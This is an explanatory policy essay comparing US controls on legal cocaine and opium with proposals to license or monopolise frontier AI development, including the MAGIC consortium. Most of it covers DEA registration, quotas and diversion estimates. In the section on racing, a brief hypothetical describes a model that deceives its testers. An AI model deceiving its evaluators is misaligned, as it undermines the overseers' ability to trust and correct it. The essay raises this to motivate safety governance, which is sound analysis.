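# One licensed supplier: US cocaine and opium controls as a model for restricting frontier AI

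## The legal makers of cocaine and opium drugs, and what would be licensed in AI

The United States bans most trade in cocaine and opium, but it lets a small number of companies import the plant material and make medicines from it. One of them, the chemical manufacturer Stepan Company, turns coca leaf into cocaine for medical use and a cocaine-free extract that flavours Coca-Cola at its plant in Maywood, New Jersey. Stepan operates under the Controlled Substances Act (CSA), the 1970 law that sorts drugs into schedules and governs who may make, sell and hold them. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) applies the law by granting each maker and importer a registration, equivalent to a licence, which it can revoke.

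Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would similarly have a government let one developer, or a few, build or offer the most dangerous AI models and forbid everyone else to do so. The drug system is a natural precedent to study because it has run for more than fifty years and has produced a long public record of applications, objections and lawsuits. Contrary to a common belief, American law does not give one company a monopoly on coca.

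### From coca leaf to medical cocaine

The CSA sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II is for drugs with a high potential for abuse that have an accepted medical use, and it includes coca leaf, cocaine and raw opium.

Stepan needs two registrations because DEA treats importing and manufacturing as separate activities. Stepan applied for both on 2 February 2026. DEA's *Importer of Controlled Substances Application* (2026) covers only coca leaves, from which the company said it would make other controlled substances for its customers. DEA's *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Application* (2026) lists cocaine and ecgonine, a closely related compound from which chemists can make cocaine. Stepan planned to use both as intermediates inside the plant or sell them.

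DEA granted the import registration on 13 April, ten weeks after Stepan applied. According to DEA's *Importer of Controlled Substances Registration* (2026), nobody had objected or asked for a hearing. The agency had inspected and tested the company's physical security, verified that it obeyed state and local law, and reviewed its background. The process was much the same a year earlier, when Stepan applied at the end of January (DEA, *Importer of Controlled Substances Application*, 2025) and was registered by late April (DEA, *Importer of Controlled Substances Registration*, 2025). Stepan's place in the trade therefore depends on a registration it applies for every year.

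Less public information is available about the leaf. *Jersey puts the coca in Coca-Cola*, by the radio station New Jersey 101.5, gives an estimate of 100 metric tons of leaf a year, mainly from Peru. The Washington Times (2007) named Albo Export as Stepan's purchasing agent in Bolivia, and cited a Bolivian legislator, Sergio Medinacelli, who confirmed that both Peru and Bolivia export "small quantities" each year for Coca-Cola. At Maywood, Stepan removes the cocaine and uses the "spent" leaf, which keeps its flavour, to make the extract that Coca-Cola buys. Coca-Cola dropped cocaine from its recipe in about 1903.

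The cocaine goes to pharmaceutical firms. DEA's *Roxane Laboratories, Inc.; Intent To Allow the Importation of a Schedule II* (1998), which settled a dispute from the 1990s, gives the clearest account of this trade. At the time, Mallinckrodt bought coca paste, a crude form of cocaine, from Stepan and refined it into cocaine hydrochloride, the salt that doctors use. No other company in the country made the salt in bulk. Roxane and similar firms bought it from Mallinckrodt, packaged it in various forms and sold it for medical use.

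Doctors wanted cocaine because no other single drug both numbed tissue and narrowed blood vessels, but they were finding substitutes. Staff at one Vermont hospital cut their use of cocaine solution by two-thirds by using mixtures of other drugs, though the ear, nose and throat surgeons kept it for major trauma and operations. A witness for Mallinckrodt told DEA that legal consumption in the United States had fallen from 500 kilograms in 1988 to 300 in 1995. The market is very small, which partly explains why so few companies have wanted to be in it.

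### Is Stepan the sole legal supplier?

The New Jersey station's description of Maywood as the only facility in the country that DEA allows to import and process coca leaf is wrong as of 2026. DEA registered Veranova, a company in West Deptford, New Jersey, as an importer on 20 August 2026, in its *Importer of Controlled Substances Registration* (2026). Veranova's application had covered coca leaves, raw opium and four other substances, according to Govly's *Application to Import Controlled Substances for API Manufacturing and Research* (2026), a commercial summary of the notice. The company had also applied to import the same six substances in November 2024. DEA's *Importer of Controlled Substances Application* (2025) records that it wanted the leaf to make active pharmaceutical ingredients, which are the drug substances before they are made into tablets or solutions.

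SpecGx, of St. Louis, applied to DEA to import coca leaf, raw opium and poppy straw concentrate in January 2024, February 2025 (DEA, 2025) and February 2026 (DEA, *Importer of Controlled Substances Application*, 2026). These applications are weaker evidence against the "sole supplier" label than Veranova's registration, because an application shows only what a company wants permission to do.

Other companies have asked to make cocaine without importing the leaf. Pisgah Laboratories, in North Carolina, applied a week after Stepan. Purisys, in Georgia, applied to make more than fifty drugs, including cocaine (DEA, *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Application*, 2026). Benuvia, in Texas, applied to make 17 drugs (DEA, *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Application*, 2026) and received its registration in July (DEA, *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Registration*,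 2026). Another company, Curium, wants to import ecgonine, according to PolicyRisk's *Curium US Applies to Import Cocaine Precursor Ecgonine Legally* (2026).

| Company | Request | Step reached in 2026 | Purpose the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepan | Import coca leaf | Registration, April | Making other controlled substances for customers |
| Stepan | Make cocaine and ecgonine | Application, February | Intermediates inside the plant, or sale |
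| Veranova | Import coca leaf | Registration, August | Active ingredients (as stated in its 2024 application) |
| SpecGx | Import coca leaf | Application, February | Active ingredients |
| Purisys | Make cocaine and ecgonine | Application, February | Active ingredients and laboratory reference standards |
| Benuvia | Make cocaine and ecgonine | Registration, July | Internal research and dosage development |
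| Pisgah | Make cocaine | Application, February | Internal research and sale |

This doesn't mean that a second company is importing coca leaf by the ton. A registered importer still needs import permits, which DEA uses to control the actual amounts, and the notices don't give tonnages. "Sole supplier" is a poor description of the law, but Stepan may well remain the only company that buys leaf on a commercial scale, perhaps because it has a customer for the spent leaf as well as for the cocaine.

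### How DEA decides who may enter

Congress set the test for new bulk makers of Schedule I and II drugs in section 823(a) of title 21 of the US Code, and DEA applies the same test to importers. DEA must register an applicant if it finds that registration serves the public interest and fits US treaty obligations. The section lists six factors for judging the public interest, five of which one would expect in any licensing law: compliance with state and local law, technical progress, past convictions, experience and existing safeguards, and anything else relevant to public health and safety.

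Companies have fought over the remaining factor, the first on the list, which concerns diversion of legally made drugs into illegal use. DEA is to maintain effective controls against diversion by limiting importers and bulk makers "to a number of establishments which can produce an adequate and uninterrupted supply" under "adequately competitive conditions."

Established suppliers have tended to read this wording as requiring DEA to turn newcomers away once there are enough companies to meet medical need with reasonable competition. DEA has mostly read it as allowing the agency to limit the number of companies when an extra one would make diversion harder to control. Otherwise, it accepts qualified applicants.

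The leading case on this point is *Noramco of Delaware, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court. In the late 1990s, only Noramco and Mallinckrodt could import the opium materials used in prescription painkillers. Johnson Matthey, which made oxycodone and hydrocodone, had to buy its inputs from them. In December 1998 it applied to import for itself. Noramco and Mallinckrodt objected and asked for a hearing, and DEA did not approve the application until May 2002, on condition that Johnson Matthey's facilities passed inspection. Noramco then sued.

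Noramco had a reasonable textual argument. Congress wrote a nearly identical list of factors for the less dangerous drugs in Schedules III and IV, but left out the words about limiting the number of establishments. Noramco argued that those words must therefore have some effect in section 823(a), and that DEA was ignoring them. It also relied on testimony from a former head of DEA, Peter Bensinger, who thought the public interest called for far fewer companies "than would be appropriate in a free market."

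The court disagreed. It said Congress's stated purpose was to control diversion, and limiting the number of companies was only a means to that end. The language about limiting the number still mattered where more companies would weaken control. But because DEA had found Johnson Matthey's safeguards effective, and Noramco did not dispute that finding, the agency did not have to consider whether the market needed another importer. A DEA regulation supported this reading, since it did not require the agency to cap the number of makers merely because a smaller number could produce enough.

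The judges held only that the text was ambiguous and DEA's reading was reasonable, not that it was the best one. That was all the *Chevron* doctrine then required. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but said that earlier decisions resting on it would stand. A court considering the question afresh would have to choose between the two readings itself.

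The same lawsuit covered a second newcomer, Penick, which DEA had admitted in 2003. Penick's application included coca leaves as well as opium, so a company other than Stepan had permission to import the leaf more than twenty years ago. DEA did examine competition when it considered Penick, and found it inadequate. Prices of the active ingredients had risen steeply between 1991 and 2000, and the rise did not closely follow the cost of raw materials. Customers had sometimes switched between Noramco and Mallinckrodt, but DEA found no evidence that price was a reason. The court accepted these findings.

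Penick soon changed sides. When Chattem Chemicals applied to import the same raw materials, Penick opposed the application and went to court with Mallinckrodt's support (D.C. Circuit, 2007). It argued that DEA had ignored how another importer would affect diversion throughout the distribution chain, and had made the objectors carry the burden of proof. It lost on both points, according to FindLaw's *Penick Corp. v. DEA* (2007). Opposition to new competitors is not limited to opium. In the D.C. Circuit's *MD Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, which concerned the stimulant methylphenidate, MD argued that the market was competitive enough without Mallinckrodt. One should be wary of an established supplier's warnings about safety, because a company can argue for entry as an applicant and against it a few years later.

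Roxane, which packaged Mallinckrodt's cocaine, wanted to import finished cocaine hydrochloride, so it also had to overcome the CSA's ban on importing finished Schedule I and II drugs. The ban has three exceptions: an emergency shortage, limited amounts for research, and inadequate competition among domestic makers that registering more makers would not fix. Roxane relied on the third. Mallinckrodt replied, correctly, that it could already supply the whole country.

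DEA sided with Roxane. Mallinckrodt's prices had risen 2,355 percent between 1983 and 1995, while an economist, Keith Leffler, estimated that its costs had risen no more than 643 percent. His estimate relied on several assumptions about the company's early profits and expenses, but Mallinckrodt refused to disclose its costs and so did not rebut it. US buyers paid $31,000 a kilogram, while buyers in the foreign markets DEA examined paid 13 to 22 percent of that. The official who decided the case doubted whether competition could ever count as adequate with fewer than two manufacturers. Roxane got its registration and was still renewing it four years later, according to DEA's *Importer of Controlled Substances; Notice of Registration* (2002).

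DEA has not always been so welcoming to applicants. In *Denial of Application*, it turned down Lyle Craker, who wanted to grow marijuana for medical researchers. The University of Mississippi was already doing so for the federal government. DEA began from the stricter position that it "must limit the number of producers" to what an adequate and competitive supply requires.

A company can therefore become the only US supplier of a drug because nobody else applies, or because DEA concludes that another supplier would make diversion harder to control. The law allows a sole supplier but does not require one. Since the *Noramco* ruling, a sole supplier cannot keep a rival out merely by showing that it already makes enough of the drug.

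Entry can still be slow. Stepan's unopposed renewal took ten weeks, but Johnson Matthey waited more than three years for conditional approval and another two for the litigation to end, although DEA found nothing wrong with its safeguards.

### Opium: more companies, and limits on where it comes from

American factories receive the poppy as raw opium (the dried sap of the seed pod), poppy straw (the dried plant), or a concentrate made from the straw. Processors extract morphine, codeine and thebaine from these materials and convert some of what they extract into oxycodone and hydrocodone.

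The legal opium trade once looked like the cocaine trade, with Mallinckrodt as the only supplier until Noramco joined in 1994. Johnson Matthey, Penick and Chattem followed, each over the objections of existing suppliers. The trade has stayed open to several firms. Veranova, registered in 2026, had applied for raw opium and poppy straw concentrate as well as coca. Purisys applied for the same two opium materials and ecgonine (DEA, *Importer of Controlled Substances Application*), and DEA approved its application (*Importer of Controlled Substances Registration*). SpecGx and Noramco have also applied, according to PolicyRisk's *Company Seeks Permission to Import Mystery Controlled Substances*. PolicyRisk's *Bright Green Eyes Importing Controlled Substances Legally* (2025) reports that Bright Green, a would-be entrant, requested raw opium, poppy straw and the concentrate in July 2025.

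Import rules are looser for raw plant material than for finished drugs. DEA may admit whatever amount it finds necessary for medical, scientific and other legitimate purposes, without first finding that domestic competition has failed. But under the 80/20 rule, a regulation DEA adopted in 1981, at least 80 percent of the narcotic raw material imported into the United States must come originally from Turkey and India, which leaves at most 20 percent for all other countries combined. The rule does not limit how many American companies may buy the material.

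In the *Noramco* case, Noramco also argued that Penick's production method was less efficient and would need more Indian opium, so more of the crop would reach traffickers in India. DEA's administrative law judge called the claim "speculative at best," particularly because nobody yet knew what effect wider use of a thebaine-rich poppy would have. The D.C. Circuit agreed, pointing to testimony that Penick could make oxycodone from that poppy too, and added that DEA could reasonably consider only diversion inside the United States. DEA may therefore approve an importer without considering the effects of the extra demand in the countries that grow the crop.

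A separate body, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), supervises controlled drugs internationally. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and two later treaties, governments send the Board estimates and statistical reports, which it uses to monitor cultivation, manufacture and trade, according to the UN. The aim is to ensure that controlled drugs are available for medicine and science, and only for those uses. The Board is independent of the governments it monitors. Its secretariat is administratively part of the UN's drugs and crime office but answers only to the Board on matters of substance, according to the INCB.

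According to UN News (2026), the Board found that diversion of legally produced narcotic drugs into illicit markets is "very low." That is encouraging, though the Board helps run the system it was assessing. The finding also covers only legally produced drugs, which traffickers who grow and refine their own coca don't need.

Mallinckrodt argued against Roxane that the United States would break the Single Convention by importing cocaine while a domestic company could meet the whole demand. DEA answered that import permits and quotas would prevent a surplus, and that this was enough to comply with the treaty. On the agency's reading, then, the treaty limits how much of a drug a country may have on hand but not how many companies may supply it.

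### The four controls

The American system combines four kinds of control, which are easier to compare with anything else once they have separate names.

Entry means controlling who may take part, which DEA does through registration and the test in section 823(a). Quantity means controlling how much they may make or import. These controls include import permits and the aggregate production quota, which caps how much of one drug all American makers together may produce in a year. Tracking means controlling where the drug goes. In 1970 a House committee described the aim as a "closed" system of distribution among legitimate handlers. DEA wanted to evaluate Johnson Matthey's security and record keeping before the first shipment arrived. Revocation means being able to take away the registration of a company that breaks the rules.

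A government can set the number of suppliers and the size of the supply separately. DEA could register ten makers of a drug and hold their combined output to a few hundred kilograms, or register one and let it produce far more.

### What a licence would cover in AI

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer usually starts with roughly random weights, feeds the model huge quantities of text or other data, and has computers adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's output. The scale of training is measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the computers carry out. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and training one generally takes many specialised chips in large data centres.

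Once a model is trained, anyone with a copy of its weights and suitable computers can run it. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and run the model on their own computers, answering requests that customers send over the internet. These developers can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close customers' accounts. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. People can then run these open-weight models privately, modify them and pass them on, and the developers cannot recall the copies.

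A government could license the training of a model or access to it. A training licence would permit a developer to create a model above some threshold, such as a certain amount of training compute. An exclusive developer is the only body in a country, or in the world, allowed to train the most advanced AI. An access licence would permit someone to use a model that a regulator judges dangerous, or to offer it to others. A training licence is closer to Stepan's registration to make cocaine, while an access licence is more like the rules for the wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors who handle the drug afterwards.

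A government could require licences for training or for access without requiring both. With only training licences, a licensed developer could sell its model to anybody. Any company with enough chips could train a dangerous model if the government licensed only access, and would need permission only when it or its customers wanted to use the model. Much of the disagreement among advocates of licensing is about which gap is worse.

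The four controls have counterparts in AI, but they would not be equally effective. Entry controls transfer easily, since a regulator can decide who gets a licence. Quantity is harder to control because using a model does not use it up. Once surgeons have used a kilogram of cocaine, Stepan must import more coca leaf before anyone can make another. A single set of weights can answer any number of requests, and copying it costs almost nothing. Tracking therefore has to begin with one file, since a single theft can give someone else the entire product. Revocation works on a company that serves a model from its own computers, because a regulator can order it to switch the model off, but it does very little about weights that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

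## How the yearly drug quotas are set

Besides registering the firms that may make a controlled drug, DEA decides every year how much of it they may make. Section 826 of title 21 of the US Code requires a quota for each drug in Schedules I and II, and for three other chemicals, including the decongestant pseudoephedrine. Part 1303 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure. DEA estimates the country's needs, proposes a national total for each drug, takes public comments and issues a final order. It also gives each firm its own quota and can change the figures during the year.

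The national total, or aggregate production quota, has to cover medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, lawful exports and reserve stocks. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) lists the totals for 2026. DEA had proposed slightly different totals five weeks earlier in the Federal Register (2025), the government's daily journal of official notices.

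| Drug | Proposed, November 2025 (grams) | Final, January 2026 (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 150 | 150 |
| Cocaine | 60,492 | 60,492 |
| Opium powder | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Opium tincture | 530,837 | 530,837 |
| Morphine (for sale) | 20,689,632 | 23,000,000 |
| Oxycodone (for sale) | 50,237,652 | 50,237,652 |
| Lisdexamfetamine | 42,057,460 | 51,290,743 |

The cocaine cap is about 60 kilograms, a fifth of what Mallinckrodt's witness said Americans legally consumed in 1995. The oxycodone cap is about 830 times larger. Most Schedule I drugs have caps of 30 grams or less, presumably for laboratory use. Any Schedule I or II drug that isn't on the list has a cap of zero. Coca leaf isn't on the list, which implies that nobody may produce it in the United States and that Stepan has to import it.

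DEA sets two quotas for some drugs, one for the amount sold as the drug itself ("for sale") and one for the amount made into something else ("for conversion"). For example, most methods of making lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), use d-amphetamine as an intermediate, so when DEA raises the lisdexamfetamine quota, it also has to raise the conversion quota for d-amphetamine.

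The law requires DEA to set the totals by weight of drug, not by number of tablets or vials, so the agency can move production between tablets and injections when one runs short. Weight is also a dependable measure, since a gram of cocaine is the same amount of drug whoever makes it. Training compute is a less dependable measure of a model's ability, because two developers can use the same amount and get quite different results.

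### Estimating what the country needs

DEA's regulations list seven factors for setting the quotas. Four concern the industry's business: the amount of the drug that manufacturers disposed of in the current year and the two before it, whether that amount is rising or falling, how much stock they hold, and how much firms have asked to buy for the coming year. The fifth is diversion, and the sixth is information from federal health agencies and the states. The seventh is a catch-all that includes changes in medical practice, strikes, floods and fires.

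Manufacturers report their sales, stocks and forecasts to DEA. Manufacturers and distributors also report shipments to ARCOS, a DEA database, monthly or quarterly. DEA buys prescription and sales data from IQVIA, a commercial data company, and since February 2024 it has used an IQVIA product that tracks sales abroad. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, supplies a forecast of medical use in the United States. For the 2026 quotas, DEA asked for that forecast in March 2025 and received it in July.

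DEA found that medical use of seven opioids, including oxycodone, morphine and fentanyl, had fallen by an average of 10.56 percent between 2023 and 2024. It expected the decline to continue, and companies were also asking for much less oxycodone to develop new products, so it proposed lower quotas for all seven. The proposed oxycodone cut was 6.24 percent, according to Anson (2025) in *‘Stop This Insanity’*, a Pain News Network article.

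Medical use of the main ADHD stimulants, by contrast, rose by an average of 6.74 percent over the same period. For lisdexamfetamine, DEA extended recent trends and predicted that American use would grow by 8.94 percent in 2026 and exports by 14.85 percent, because 29 other countries had approved the brand-name version. It also found that bulk makers had started 2025 with less stock than the 40 percent the rules allow. Both the growing demand and the low stocks supported a higher quota.

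Several commenters objected that DEA relied too much on old sales figures and lacked current ones. DEA replied that it also used current sales data, FDA's projections and what manufacturers told it about their plans. In March 2025 it had asked roughly 700 manufacturers and distributors to report to ARCOS monthly, but the rules still let them report quarterly. One manufacturer wanted to see the data behind the quotas. DEA refused because the data include other companies' confidential information and its contract with IQVIA forbids sharing. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the calculation.

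### Estimating diversion

Congress added a step in 2018 with the SUPPORT Act, a law on opioid addiction and treatment. When DEA sets any quota for fentanyl, hydrocodone, hydromorphone, oxycodone or oxymorphone, it must estimate how much of the drug people divert and then make "appropriate quota reductions." It must also consider overdose deaths, abuse and the effect on public health, in consultation with the Department of Health and Human Services.

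Nobody can observe diversion directly, so DEA begins with the databases in which states record prescriptions for controlled drugs. It asked the states to count patients who met any of three "red flags":

- They saw three or more prescribers within 90 days and received an opioid after each visit.
- They received a daily dose equivalent to more than 240 milligrams of morphine.
- They paid for the whole prescription in cash, without claiming on insurance.

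Thirty-one states and three territories, by DEA's count, had replied by July 2025. DEA worked out what percentage of their population had received a flagged prescription for each drug and projected that percentage forward to 2026. It multiplied the result by the drug's forecast national sales, and added the amount that companies and pharmacies had reported stolen or lost. As a formula:

D = (p × S) + L

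Here D is estimated diversion in grams, p is the projected share of people with a flagged prescription, S is forecast sales and L is reported theft and loss. For oxycodone, flagged prescriptions came to 302,819 grams and theft and loss to 43,978 grams. Part of the theft and loss was at a company where, in January 2025, DEA inspectors found oxycodone missing from several stages of production. DEA fined the company, which gave up its registration.

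| Drug | Flagged prescriptions (grams) | Theft and loss (grams) | Total (grams) | Total as a share of the 2026 quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone | 302,819 | 43,978 | 346,797 | 0.7% |
| Hydrocodone | 124,656 | 18,765 | 143,421 | 0.5% |
| Hydromorphone | 477 | 1,653 | 2,130 | 0.1% |
| Fentanyl | 27 | 78 | 105 | 0.01% |
| Oxymorphone | 0 | 97 | 97 | 0.02% |

(The shares for oxycodone, hydrocodone and oxymorphone use the "for sale" quota.)

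Commenters objected that honest patients raise red flags too. A patient may see several prescribers because a doctor has retired or an illness needs several specialists, and may pay cash after losing insurance. DEA accepted that this could happen but said that, in its experience, such prescriptions were "minimal and unlikely to significantly impact the diversion calculation." It gave no supporting figures. DEA had been more cautious in its proposal, where it said it would have to investigate further before concluding that any flagged prescription had been diverted.

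The commenters have the stronger argument, but the formula has another weakness that lowers the estimate. The percentage p is a share of all residents of the responding states, but DEA applies it to sales of a drug that only some of them take. If 10 percent of residents take a drug and 1 percent have a flagged prescription for it, then 10 percent of patients are under suspicion, but the formula counts only 1 percent of sales. DEA could have avoided this problem by using the quantities dispensed on flagged prescriptions, which the states had also sent. The formula also omits overdose deaths, although DEA says it considers them. DEA was late in requesting data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which it described as inadvertent, and the diversion estimates did not change between the proposal and the final order.

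These faults have little effect on the quotas. The oxycodone quota fell by about 3.3 million grams from 2025 to 2026, mostly because medical use fell. The entire diversion estimate is roughly a tenth of that cut. If DEA had treated every flagged prescription as legitimate, it could have justified a quota about 0.6 percent higher.

### The proposal, the comments and the final order

DEA must publish its proposed totals and let anyone comment. It published the 2026 proposal on 28 November 2025 and gave the public until 15 December. Commenters questioned the short period or asked for more time in 25 submissions. DEA said the period was short partly because of the government shutdown, which lasted from 1 October to 12 November.

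DEA still received 5,044 comments, many from patients with chronic pain or ADHD who had trouble filling prescriptions. Sixty commenters suggested a public hearing. DEA declined because only states can require it to hold one, and only in certain situations.

The Administrator signed the final order on 31 December 2025, and it took effect on 5 January 2026. Anson (2026) points out in *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* that this was 35 days after the statutory deadline of 1 December. The deadline gives manufacturers time to prepare for the coming year. DEA published its proposal three days before the deadline, so it had no realistic chance of meeting it.

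The final order raised eight of the proposed quotas and left those for oxycodone, cocaine and both opium products unchanged. The lisdexamfetamine quota rose 22 percent from the proposal and the morphine quota 11 percent. The other six increases were for psilocybin and psilocyn (the active compounds in hallucinogenic mushrooms), the hallucinogen dimethyltryptamine, the opium compound oripavine, and two forms of amphetamine. DEA gave no separate reason for any of the increases. This is puzzling for morphine, because DEA had just proposed a small cut on the ground that doctors were using less of it. Drug companies and palliative care groups had commented on the morphine quota and may have persuaded the agency, but the order does not make that clear.

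### From the national total to each firm

A registered maker cannot produce any of the national total without its own manufacturing quota, which is the most of one drug it may make in a year. The firm applies on a standard form, and DEA bases the amount on the firm's estimated "net disposal," roughly what it will sell or use up, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute article *The DEA Quota System*. For a new maker, DEA has to estimate net disposal for the first year. The agency may also consider any other factor it finds relevant, and a firm that wants more can apply for an increase.

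A newcomer therefore has to persuade DEA twice, first to register it and then to give it a worthwhile quota. An established firm can point to its past sales, which a newcomer doesn't have.

A procurement quota limits how much of a drug a firm may buy as an input. A company that makes cocaine needs a manufacturing quota, and a company that buys the cocaine to bottle it needs a procurement quota. Congress wrote manufacturing quotas into the statute, but DEA created procurement quotas by regulation, as Brookings' *Bound by quota* explains. Procurement quotas apply to firms that make active ingredients, finished medicines or repackaged products. DEA therefore controls the amount at each step between the bulk maker and the finished product, even though the national total covers only production.

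DEA's *Management of Quotas for Controlled Substances and List I Chemicals* (2023) defined the types of quota in the regulations and further divided a firm's quota into smaller ones for specific purposes. DEA therefore limits what the firm does with the drug as well as how much it has.

The timing of quotas can also limit production. The statute provides for one manufacturing quota a year, but Brookings, a Washington research institute, found that DEA usually grants it in stages. A manufacturer may have to apply several times to get the full amount, and the last part can arrive too late in the year to be used to make medicine. In April 2024 DEA told manufacturers that it would grant procurement quotas for commercial Schedule II production every six months, except for injectable drugs, which kept their annual quotas. DEA said this would make the system more agile and help prevent shortages.

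Brookings (2026) was doubtful about a rule that would tie the instalments to each manufacturer's production plans. If a batch fails or a machine breaks, the plan changes, and a quota that DEA matched to the old plan is no use. The manufacturer needs some spare quota to recover, and instalments set by expected need leave very little.

### Changes during the year

DEA can revise the national totals after the year has begun. Ordinarily it publishes a proposed adjustment, takes comments and then issues a final order. In 2024 it proposed adjustments to that year's quotas on 25 September and published the final version on 17 December (DEA, 2024), which left manufacturers two weeks to use any increase.

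A separate provision, section 826(h), lets DEA act faster on drug shortages. DEA used it in *Adjustment to the Aggregate Production Quota for Lisdexamfetamine and d-Amphetamine (for Conversion)* (2025), published that September. It had adjusted the same two quotas in September 2024.

DEA's list of notices shows three announcements in November 2026. On 10 November the agency issued a final order under section 826(h) for hydromorphone, methylphenidate and two forms of amphetamine. The order raised all four quotas immediately, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Caps 2026 Drug Production*. On the same day DEA proposed its quotas for 2027. On 25 November, with five weeks of the year remaining, it proposed a wider set of adjustments for 2026. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA Adjusts Cannabis-Related And Psychedelic Drug Production Quotas For 2026* that these include changes for some psychedelic and cannabis-related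 compounds, and that DEA also previewed new production limits for medical marijuana, which the Trump administration had moved to a different schedule.

Before DEA finished the 2026 order, palliative care groups and manufacturers complained that it was cutting the hydromorphone quota while injectable hydromorphone was in shortage. DEA answered that injectable products used less than 5 percent of the quota for each opioid concerned, and that its opioid quotas were enough for all legitimate needs in 2026. Ten months later, it decided that the hydromorphone quota was too low. The reversal shows how uncertain these forecasts are, even for a drug with a long sales record, though it doesn't show that the quota caused the shortage.

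The 2027 quotas will also be late. PolicyRisk gives 10 December 2026 as the last day for comments, nine days after the deadline for the final order.

### When a quota does not restrain production

A quota restrains a manufacturer only if the manufacturer would otherwise have made more, so a quota that DEA raises whenever demand rises has no effect. The national totals tend to follow the market because four of DEA's seven factors measure what the industry has been selling, storing and ordering.

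Pharmacy Times' *Debunking the Myths of Controlled Substance Quotas* (2018) argued that DEA could not use quotas to curb the opioid epidemic at all. It said that prescriptions determine most of the quota, and that apart from small effects from research and product development, only a change in what doctors prescribe can lower it. When DEA proposed a 20 percent cut in the main opioid quotas for 2018, it did cite sales data showing that demand had already dropped, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *DEA wants to slash opioid production* (2017).

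If doctors prescribe more of an opioid than is good for their patients, sales rise, and the higher sales support a higher quota the following year. Unwise prescriptions count towards the country's estimated need as much as sensible ones. A quota set this way gives little protection against a drug that doctors overprescribe, because the drug can do harm without leaving the legal system.

The SUPPORT Act was supposed to loosen the link between quotas and sales by making DEA subtract diversion. The year after it passed, DEA proposed reductions that would have left the quotas for six opioids 53 percent below their 2016 level, according to *DEA proposes to cut opioid production in half* in Becker's Hospital Review. Anson described the 2026 proposal as the tenth yearly cut in a row. It is hard to say how much of this decline the Act caused, because the cuts began before it passed and use of the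 drugs was falling, at least in the later years. The diversion estimates for 2026 are too small to have had much effect. They also miss much overprescribing, because a doctor who prescribes too many ordinary doses to insured patients raises none of the three red flags.

DEA noted in its 2023 rule that the Act requires it to reduce quotas after estimating diversion but does not require it to increase them. If DEA overestimates diversion, the cap can fall below what patients need, and the people who go without may not be the ones who were diverting the drug.

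In a February 2026 report, Brookings described the quota system as the most far-reaching of DEA's controls on supply but also as a "blunt instrument." In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, Marta Wosinska proposes that FDA run the quotas instead of DEA. FDA already forecasts medical need, but DEA, whose main job is to stop diversion, currently decides how to use that forecast.

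## The case for one exclusive developer of the most advanced AI

Some people want a single body to train the most advanced AI models, with governments stopping or discouraging everyone else from doing so. This would be stricter than the US arrangement for coca. They want it partly because nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do until a developer has trained it, and sometimes not until many people have used it, whereas the DEA knows what cocaine does before it lets anyone make it.

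Most of these proposals are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that could do most or all of the economically valuable work that people do.

### Why only one?

Suppose two companies are close to building AGI, and one finds signs that its model has been deceiving the people who test it. If the company stops to investigate, its rival may finish first and take its customers. If it carries on, it may release something dangerous. Both companies might prefer to slow down, but neither wants to do so alone. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) attributes this pressure to competitors, shareholders and the companies' limited cash, and says the companies would not bear all the harm from an accident.

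A sole developer would have more freedom to pause development. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, thinks this would matter most during an "intelligence explosion," when AI systems take over improving AI and progress becomes very fast. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he argues that being able to pause then, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. He also expects a monopoly to protect its model weights from theft more easily.

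Another argument concerns when models should be tested. Many proposed AI rules would require testing after a developer has finished a model. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, consider that too late because a model's abilities can grow quickly during training. They point out that governments do not wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before controlling it. They want people to monitor advanced models throughout training and abort the run if dangerous abilities appear, which they believe requires a single central facility.

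That last step is the weakest, because the need to monitor training does not by itself require a monopoly. A government could station inspectors at several companies and give them the power to halt training. The argument about racing supports exclusivity more directly, but it is based on developers' incentives rather than on measurements of how much they cut corners.

### MAGIC: a worldwide monopoly

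Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world that could legally train models above a certain amount of compute. Countries would create it by treaty and impose a moratorium on such training everywhere else. National governments would closely supervise smaller training runs above a second, lower threshold.

They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which was strict even in 2023. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit, to train GPT-4, which was already on the market. Developers could still make narrow systems for tasks such as reading medical images or detecting fraud.

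To enforce the moratorium, governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above the limit. The companies already track the size of these runs for their own purposes. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The plan depends on having few organisations to watch. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model.

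Researchers at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and that have known limits. They would have to prove a design safe at that level before slowly making it more capable. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for these safer designs, so MAGIC might go for years without building anything stronger than the models it started with, an outcome they would presumably accept.

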